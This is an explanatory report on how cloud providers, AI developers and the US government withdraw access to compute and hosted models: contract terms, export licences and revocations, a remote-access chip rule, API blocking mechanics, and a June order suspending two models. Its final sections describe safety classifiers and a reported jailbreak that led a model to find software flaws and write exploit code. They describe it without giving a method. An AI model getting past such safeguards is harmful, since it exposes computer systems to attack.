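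The wording of the post suggests that SpaceX would decide. SpaceX has a commercial interest in the decision because it could use the chips for Grok. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also had an unstable opinion of Anthropic. He called the company "evil" and "misanthropic" three months before the deal, but by May he said that nobody there had "set off my evil detector". Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated an 80% chance that the deal would last two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing course.

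SpaceX would also have trouble finding evidence. A data-centre owner can measure a tenant's electricity use and data traffic, but these reveal little about what the tenant's models are doing for millions of users. SpaceX would probably have to rely on press reports or on incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed. Because a landlord could use such disclosures against its tenant, a clause meant to make AI safer would also give the tenant a reason to publish fewer of them.

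A harm condition, if it exists, would matter even though SpaceX can leave without giving a reason. The ordinary exit takes 90 days, while a harm condition could work at once and could apply before the ordinary exit becomes available. Under the June terms, the wait for the ordinary exit to become available was three months. As of early December, SpaceX cannot recover the first block of capacity by giving notice until April, so an immediate right to reclaim it would save about four months. The October terms made any such right more valuable by lengthening the period in which neither side can cancel.

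A usable version of the clause would name an event that someone other than SpaceX could confirm, such as a finding by an agreed evaluator that a particular model had caused deaths or was likely to. It would also limit the immediate suspension to the chips running that model. For anything slower or more debatable, the 90 days' notice is already enough, and it doesn't require anyone to define harm to humanity.

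### Customers that lost access

Providers have used their ordinary terms against large, well-known customers. In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, according to Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025). Anthropic cited its ban on using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard industry practice. Wired mentions no cure period, and Anthropic's current terms would not require one before a suspension.

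Both companies had a point, because AI developers routinely compare their models with competitors' models, and comparing coding ability can also help a developer improve its own product. The ban on building a competing product doesn't define where testing ends and building begins. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which made the withdrawal narrower than it first appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August anyway, and later that month the two companies published the results of safety tests on each other's models.

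Anthropic's next large withdrawal of access came on 5 September 2025, when *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company could have lost access to Claude even if it had followed every usage rule, and would have needed a change of ownership to regain it.

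Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop competing ones. The change took effect immediately, according to the Financial Times, and an Anthropic executive told the paper it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy is part of Anthropic's commercial terms, which now give customers 30 days before most amendments take effect but don't make clear whether that delay also covers a change to a separate policy. Customers must cooperate when Anthropic asks them to verify their identity, which helps to enforce the rule, though a chain of holding companies can make indirect ownership hard to establish.

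Microsoft's case involved a government customer and a much longer investigation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review and said its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

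Smith said Microsoft reached this conclusion by examining its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without looking at the customer's content. This protects customers' privacy but limits what a provider can prove. Billing records can show that a unit rents a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not whose phone calls are stored there. Microsoft needed outside reporting to know what to look for. An earlier review, which it described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

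Microsoft cut off particular subscriptions for cloud storage and AI services but kept its other contracts with the Israeli government, including those for cybersecurity. The cut-off came seven weeks after the August article and may have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer it to AWS. A suspension on the first day might have stopped the move, but Microsoft would then have acted against a military customer based on a newspaper report.

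### What customers negotiate

Large customers usually don't accept the standard terms. CoreWeave, for instance, signed separate *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI and Meta. Both are public only in redacted form, so outsiders can't fully compare the biggest buyers' terms with the standard ones.

The most obvious protection for a customer to request is a longer period in which the provider cannot cancel. Anthropic obtained this from SpaceX between June and October, while also agreeing to spend far more. Cape Fear Advisors describes a comparable contract between Google and SpaceX, for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, which neither side could cancel before the end of 2026. The contract also protected Google against late delivery. If SpaceX missed its deadline of 30 September, it had a one-month cure period, after which Google could terminate or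 take fewer chips for a lower fee.

A longer notice period offers little protection if its exceptions cover the most likely causes of a cut-off. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, except in an emergency, when it has to comply with the law, or when it loses rights to third-party intellectual property. In those cases the customer gets as much notice as is "reasonably practicable". When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, that notice was only a matter of hours. A contract cannot override such an order, but it could require the provider to offer a substitute model immediately, stop charging for the withdrawn one, and let the customer leave without paying the rest of its minimum commitment.

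A customer may also want to keep using an older model after the provider releases a better one. Companies test their software against a particular model, and a replacement that scores higher on benchmarks may still format its answers differently or refuse requests that the old one accepted. A useful clause would identify the exact version, guarantee it until a fixed date and give the customer time to run both versions side by side. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement offers less protection. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is a short time to discover that a model has become worse at a specialised task. A customer who decides to leave must then give 30 days' notice.

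Portability depends heavily on what the customer has bought. A company that trains its own model on rented chips owns the resulting weights and can take them elsewhere if it has time to copy them. A company that has adapted a hosted model normally can't take the adapted model, because the underlying weights belong to the developer. It can export its prompts, test questions and training examples, and use them to adapt a different model. A promise to return "customer data" may therefore cover these materials but not the adapted model itself. These customers most need transition help, meaning continued access at the old price for several months while they rebuild.

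The EU's Data Act gives some customers certain exit rights without negotiation. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* lets customers covered by the Act end their contract at any time with two months' written notice. The Act also requires cloud providers to help customers switch to a competitor and to give them at least 30 days to retrieve their data. However, it was designed for customers who want to leave, and does not oblige a provider to keep serving a customer it wants to drop.

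Change-of-control terms apply when one of the parties gets a new owner. The standard contracts favour the provider. Anthropic and AWS can both transfer their agreements to a buyer of the business without the customer's consent, but customers need the provider's consent to transfer theirs. A customer could ask for the same right, or for the right to leave without penalty if a competitor buys its provider.

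In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access. A change-of-control clause that took effect only when a sale closed would have preserved Windsurf's access throughout.

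## Export licences that can be changed or revoked after delivery

A cloud provider can't cut off a company that owns its chips, but the company may still depend on an export licence, which is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. US licences matter most for AI because American companies design most of the leading chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences and can change or revoke them after the goods have arrived.

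### What a licence controls after delivery

Under *Part 750*, the section of BIS's regulations on licensing procedure, a licence covers only the goods, parties and use that the exporter described in its application. Suppose a hospital group in Kazakhstan (the *end user*) obtains 500 AI chips to analyse medical scans (the *end use*). Sending 100 of the chips to a clinic in Uzbekistan would be a *re-export*. Giving them to an oil company in Kazakhstan would be an *in-country transfer*, a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The group would need permission for either, even though the chips have already left the United States and the seller may never learn of the move.

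A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If an American chip company shows controlled technology to an Iranian engineer at its office in California, the regulations treat this as an export to Iran, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. The same idea explains how an export order could cover foreigners inside the United States, as the June order to Anthropic did.

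Licences also carry conditions. For certain chips going to China, a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. For as long as the buyer rents the chips out, it must also screen its own customers to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The exporter must pass such conditions on in writing, and some licences require the foreign customer to sign for them.

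A licence normally lasts four years. When it expires, the exporter can't ship any more goods under it, but the customer keeps those already delivered.

BIS can change or revoke a licence before its four years are up. Under section 750.8, all licences are "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS (2011) amended this section to make clear that it does not need to find or expect a violation. It can also revoke a licence because the United States has since gained a foreign policy or other interest in stopping the export. A counterparty that follows every rule can therefore lose its supply because relations between two governments have worsened.

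A company applying for a licence has more protection than one that already has one. BIS must warn an applicant that it intends to refuse, explain why as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. The section on revocation requires none of these steps, and courts have little power to review the decision.

Revocation mostly affects goods that haven't arrived yet. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage, and can order a ship that has already sailed to return or unload at a port on the way. It has no comparable way to recover chips from a customer's building.

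A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it, so every past delivery becomes an unlicensed export. Another part of the regulations then prohibits anyone who knows about the violation from selling, servicing or using the goods. The customer would legally have to stop using its chips, but it might ignore the prohibition. BIS could then respond only with penalties and by cutting off whatever else the customer needs from American suppliers.

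### "Is informed" letters

A licence requirement normally comes from a public rule, but it can also come from an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June. These letters are private and can be limited to a particular product, customer or destination. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to send them about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The regulations give BIS similar powers over military uses and supercomputers. An official can give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days.

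BIS usually sends the letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security notes that they often precede a public rule. In August 2022, for instance, Nvidia received a letter about its A100 and H100 chips, and BIS published general restrictions on such chips six weeks later.

A letter works quickly and lets the government act on intelligence it doesn't want to reveal. But a competitor that hasn't received one may be free to take over the sale, and outsiders can't judge whether the government's reasons were sound. The government doesn't publish the letters, but the most important ones tend to become public because publicly traded companies have to disclose large losses. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and then took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments.

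The letter to Anthropic was far broader, as it covered every foreign national rather than a few named customers. Just Security considered that unprecedented.

### Huawei, design software and the chip plants in China

Since May 2019, American suppliers have needed a licence to sell to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The Commerce Department let Intel and Qualcomm sell it some chips, mainly for laptops and 4G phones. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, which angered Republicans in Congress, and on 7 May the department revoked several licences with immediate effect. It did not accuse either supplier of breaking the terms. Intel told investors that its quarterly revenue would fall below the midpoint of its $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion forecast. Qualcomm lost less, because Huawei was already moving to its own phone chips.

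A year later, BIS turned to the software that engineers use to design chips. Cadence, Synopsys and a subsidiary of Germany's Siemens dominate this market. In late May 2025 BIS sent the three companies letters that required a licence to supply the software to China. Synopsys told its staff there to halt sales and services, and it suspended its financial forecasts. On 2 July BIS told all three companies that the requirement no longer applied. The United States had agreed to lift it in a trade truce under which China would resume exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The Chinese customers had done nothing to regain access, and they had nothing in particular to correct.

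Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies, had an even more convenient arrangement for their memory-chip plants in China: a status called "validated end-user" that let them bring in American equipment without a licence for each shipment. On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would end this status on 31 December. The Taiwanese company TSMC also lost the status for its Nanjing plant on 31 December. BIS intended to license the supplies that existing plants needed, but not those that would expand or upgrade them. Around the deadline it granted annual licences for 2026, and the plants kept running. The companies must now renew their permission every year, whereas the earlier status had no end date.

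| Case | What the withdrawal could stop | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, May 2024 | New chips under the revoked licences | Chips in stock and laptops already sold |
| Design software, May to July 2025 | Sales, updates, support and new licence keys | Installed software with a valid key, and finished chip designs |
| Chip plants, December 2025 | Unlicensed shipments of machines, spare parts and technology | Machines already in the plants |

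Licence keys, the codes that unlock a program for a limited period, gave BIS something close to an off-switch for the design software. BIS had clarified in December 2024 that a key which unlocks or renews software needs the same permission as the software. A customer could use its installed copy until the key expired, but the supplier couldn't lawfully send a new key. If the restriction had lasted a year or two, it would probably have disabled many copies without anyone accessing customers' computers.

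The effect of a revocation therefore depends on how soon the delivered product needs something more from its supplier. A chip plant constantly needs spare parts and maintenance, while AI chips need much less. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of only about 9% a year. At that rate, a data centre that couldn't buy replacements would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. Its owner would be hurt more by being unable to buy the newer, faster chips available to competitors.

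### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent remote access to one in Malaysia. The chip had left the United States lawfully and stayed in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

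An interim final rule, which applies immediately while BIS still collects comments, now restricts this business. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by using data centres in third countries. Unusually, it added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote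 Access* (2026). The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid it by not asking questions. Suppliers are also expected to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

To calculate TPP, multiply the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

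1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The common estimate of 760 chips, which rounds the H100 to 15,800 TPP, is therefore about right. That many chips fit in 95 standard eight-chip servers. A data centre using Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, would cross the threshold with its 334th chip.

This is small by the standards of the leading developers, as Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX involved nearly 300 times as many GPUs. Running non-stop at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the ceiling for a single training run that Al Ramiah and colleagues mentioned. A Chinese company below the threshold could still adapt existing models or serve a fair number of users, but it would struggle to train a large new model at one site.

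It might therefore try to use several sites. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two sites and rents 500 H100s at each to Chinese companies. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence on its own, but if the operator links them, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and a licence is required.

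A customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, all below the threshold, and have 7,000 in total. It is less clear what would happen if the customer then connected the sites itself. The operators might not know about each other.

The rule also covers changes of use after export. For example, a Malaysian operator might buy 2,000 H100s to serve a local bank, then rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company after the bank leaves two years later. The operator would then need a licence, even though the chips have not moved, because their use has changed from a permitted to a restricted one. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the American chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the requirement, because the rule drops the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American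 content.

### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that provided more than the threshold to such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline but continues the service may "face future export restrictions".

Operators must *obtain* a licence by then, not just apply for one. But BIS gives itself up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and it can pause that period while it waits for more information or checks a foreign customer. An operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. One that applies today has 74 days left. BIS may well process these applications faster or overlook short delays, but an operator with a large loan can't count on that.

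BIS can use this threat to make a data centre operator in Johor choose between a Chinese tenant and its future supply of American chips, but BIS can't log in and disconnect the tenant itself. An operator that plans to expand will probably give up the tenant, while one with a full building and no plans to grow has less to lose. The chips already installed would keep working in either case.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for new shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and some recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access controls (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

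The licence requirement also applies within the five countries. An operator in Malaysia that loses its Chinese tenants and wants to sell its chips to a Malaysian competitor would need a licence. It could sell them more easily to an American company, so the requirement seems likely to lower the price it gets.

### Objections and early effects

Companies can file comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre projects "contestable". Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies relied on BIS's view that such rentals were not exports, so they have reason to object if BIS now treats their past conduct as suspect.

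Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest, opposed wider controls on overseas data centres before the rule came out, according to reporting by The Information summarised in iNews24 (Hwang, 2026). The case for the rule is that a model trained in Johor is just as useful to its Chinese developer as one trained in Shanghai. But the rule leaves a gap. As *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman et al., 2026) points out, a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because those chips never leave the country.

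The effects began before any operator had reached its deadline. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order. They also write that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Much of this is second-hand and only two weeks old, so the totals could change a lot.

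Reports from Malaysia are consistent with this. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), an industry source said that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". A property consultant thought that investors had become more selective but had not left. Singapore's government was still studying the rule when Garekar (2026) wrote *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

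Operators that depend on a few Chinese customers have the most to lose. According to Hwang, DayOne, a Singaporean company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October DayOne raised about $3.7 billion more to expand in Johor. If it lost that customer, its income would fall, but it would still owe the same interest on its loans.

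The US government can be slow to act when it tries to prove a breach, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US officials suspect the Singaporean company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS added the company and six related ones to its trade blacklist 17 months later, on 24 November 2026.

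The delay seems to have been about diplomacy as well as evidence. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government can postpone a well-founded restriction for diplomatic reasons, and it can also impose a restriction when there has been no breach.

Once Megaspeed was on the list, Malaysia, where the chips were, helped the United States. Its investment authority told data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, Mustaffa reported. Malaysia has direct authority over the data centres, which BIS lacks. It also had a strong incentive to cooperate, because countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements under the November rule.

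### Chip deals with the Gulf states

While access became harder for Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained some of the most generous terms available. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has let UAE government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence since 10 July 2026, but everyone else in the country still needs one.

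Eight American companies on the list, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, have approval with no end date. The other two approved companies are G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval will "automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says the two will have to apply for a new approval if they haven't become US companies by then, but it doesn't explain what becoming a US company would involve. On a literal reading, their current approval would lapse even if they met this condition, unless BIS gave notice.

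This works like a snapback clause because the old licence requirement returns if nobody acts. Unlike the Iranian snapback, it lets BIS decide alone, without a vote by other governments or any need to allege a breach.

BIS (2025) had used a similar default the previous November, when it suspended for one year a rule that extended trade restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. End dates like this suit a government that wants to keep bargaining, since it can offer relief without giving up the restriction permanently.

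Approval under the UAE list also does not override the controls on particular uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, including the November rule. G42 can receive chips for its own work without a licence, but would therefore need one if it used them to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. BIS can also revise the list without advance notice or public comment, which is how it created the list. The separate exemptions that let approved UAE buyers receive other sensitive goods can also be revised, suspended or revoked, according to eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

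The public knows much less about the assurances between Microsoft and G42. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which American officials had distrusted because of its links to China. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies. It contains assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and the responsible use of AI.

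Neither company has published the full agreement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Arbitration would spare Microsoft from suing in the UAE's courts, but a penalty alone wouldn't end G42's access, and a company with such wealthy backers might be willing to pay it. It is unclear from Smith's account whether the agreement itself lets Microsoft cut G42 off.

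Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's list. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and gave G42 the same allowance. The department said both buyers had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell which violations would lead Humain to lose its supply. BIS can revoke the licences for Humain's chips without notice whatever the conditions are.

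Neither the UAE rule nor the general rule on revocation requires a buyer to return or switch off chips that it received lawfully. If G42's approval lapses in April, the company will need a licence for new chips but can keep running the ones it has. The US government has more control over the chips that Microsoft and other American companies operate in the Gulf, because it can order an American operator to stop serving a customer and punish the operator for refusing.

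## Cutting off hosted models and cloud compute

When a government orders a company to stop serving certain people, the company's engineers have to identify those people and shut them out, preferably without disconnecting everybody else. How well they can do this depends on what the company knows about its users. Anthropic didn't know enough about its users to do this, so the June order shut out Americans too.

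### The checks on a request

Suppose an accounting firm in Toronto has built an assistant for its staff on a hosted model. Whenever an employee asks a question, the firm's program sends a request to the provider. The provider's servers run several checks before the model starts to answer, and the provider can cut the firm off at any of them.

The program attaches an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the firm's account, to each request. If the provider has disabled the key, its servers reject the request. Disabling a key normally takes effect within seconds or minutes, because a large service has to update copies of its key list on many machines. The firm's other keys still work, so this measure suits a stolen key or one misbehaving program.

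People who log in through a website or app receive a *token*, a temporary pass, after entering their password. Some systems accept a token until it expires, often after about an hour, without checking whether the account has been suspended. A provider that blocks only new logins may therefore leave a suspended user connected until the token expires. To remove that user at once, the provider has to check every request against a list of cancelled tokens.

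An account block covers all of a customer's keys and users. The provider can also refuse new accounts that use the same company name or payment card. A regional block relies mainly on the request's internet address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from. Users can easily evade it, for example by routing a connection from Shanghai through Tokyo. It also shuts out approved customers who are travelling in the blocked region.

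A *rate limit* restricts how many requests a customer can send, or how much text the model will process for it, in a given period. If the provider cut the limit to a tenth, the accounting firm could still finish its most urgent work. The provider can also withdraw access to one model and leave the others available. If the firm's program requests that model by name, it gets an error, and the assistant stops working unless a programmer has built in a substitute.

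These checks usually apply when a request arrives, so an answer the model is already writing may finish. An AI agent on a long task sends many requests and will fail at the next one after access is revoked. If it was halfway through reorganising the firm's client records, the records may be left in a worse state than before it started.

Resellers make it harder for a developer to cut off a single customer. If the Toronto firm buys access through AWS, Amazon manages the account, and the model's developer may not know the firm's name. The developer can ask Amazon to withdraw the model from everyone, but it needs Amazon's records and cooperation to remove one customer. Similarly, when an app company builds its product on the API, the company knows its users, but the developer sees only the company's key.

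The times below are typical of a well-run service, and a badly organised one could take much longer.

| Measure | Usual time to take effect | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an API key | Seconds to minutes | Other keys, stored data, past answers |
| Block new logins only | Up to an hour or more for people already logged in | Use of the service until the token expires |
| Suspend an account | Minutes | Saved copies outside the account |
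| Block a region | Minutes | Access from elsewhere |
| Lower a rate limit | Seconds to minutes | The full service, at lower volume |
| Withdraw a model everywhere | Minutes to hours, longer through resellers | Other models, past answers |
| Stop rented machines | Seconds to minutes | Work already saved, if the customer can reach it |

None of these measures affects material the customer has already copied to its own computer. Code that a model wrote still runs after the provider withdraws the model, and so do any downloaded weights.

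Data held by the provider also remains after a cutoff. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that it required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A customer could therefore lose access to the model while Anthropic still held the customer's recent conversations.

### Stopping rented machines

A cloud company that rents out chips can refuse to start new jobs, signal running jobs to save their work and stop, or switch the machines off. Cloud companies do this routinely with "spot" capacity, which they sell cheaply on the condition that they can take the machines back. AWS normally gives spot customers two minutes' warning.

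A training run can survive a sudden cutoff because developers regularly save *checkpoints*, files that let them resume training. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every two hours. It would lose at most 2,000 chip-hours of work, worth $6,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Losing the checkpoints would be far worse because the developer would have to start again.

Getting the checkpoint out takes time. Under a common training method, a checkpoint needs about 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to 14 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

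14,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

Transferring the weights alone, at 2 bytes per parameter, would take about 27 minutes. So a provider that wants to stop the computation but let the customer move its files elsewhere can shut off the chips and keep the storage open for a day. If it wants to prevent a dangerous model from being copied out, it has to block the storage first. A provider that controls the encryption keys can also disable them. This makes the files unreadable without deleting them, and it is easy to reverse.

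A tenant renting an entire data centre is harder to restrict selectively. It usually runs its own software on the machines, so the landlord may be unable to identify a particular job, let alone stop it. The landlord can disconnect the network or the electricity, but this affects everything the tenant does there, including services unrelated to the breach.

### Withdrawing part of a service

A provider can restrict access to a hosted model by customer and by subject. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company restricts Fable on one subject, cybersecurity.

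Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* monitor the conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A program's maintainer and an attacker might ask about its weaknesses in the same words, so Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

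Because of the margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm, but legitimate users are refused more often. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests, so some routine coding work fell back to Opus 4.8 when Fable returned. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but an agent may do most of a job with one model and a few steps with a weaker one, so a customer that needs consistent results has to watch for the notices.

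A provider can instead refuse everyone except those on a list of approved users. This is much easier to get right for a hundred organisations than for hundreds of millions of people. But each organisation still decides which employees can use the account, and one with lax security could let in people nobody approved.

A provider can also ration access to a model. When Fable came back, most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then had to buy credits. That was a commercial limit, but a provider could use the same setting to restore access gradually after a suspension.

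### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government beforehand and received approval to release it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday.

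Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

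None of the checks described above establishes nationality. An internet address indicates where a user is, so a Canadian in Chicago looks American and an American in Paris looks French. A payment card shows where someone banks. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every employee of its business customers and every user of apps built on its API.

Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of penalties. If it had 100 million foreign users and a test that caught 99% of them, a million would still have got through, each a possible violation. The letter threatened no penalties for blocking Americans, only for giving foreigners access. With an hour and a half to act, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises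 AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to evaluate users' nationality.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on an untested power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence, and treated API access as an export. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but points out that the military-intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia.

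The letter named this risk but did not include the evidence for it. Anthropic learned that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had also raised concerns.

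### Was the order justified?

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results minor. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help from a dozen other products after Fable was withdrawn.

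This is strong evidence about the particular report, although it comes from the company with the most to gain. It is weaker evidence about what the next bypass might have revealed. Fable's safeguards were the only barrier between its users and a model that Anthropic says outperforms "all but the most skilled human security experts" at finding and exploiting flaws, so an official could reasonably see a minor bypass as a warning of a more serious one.

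Anthropic answers that narrow and universal jailbreaks are different problems. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, and the company said at launch that some would be found. A universal jailbreak would unlock most of what the safeguards block, and nobody had found one for Fable after thousands of hours of testing. The central disagreement is over whether a narrow jailbreak makes a universal one much more likely, and the government has published nothing that would help an outsider decide.

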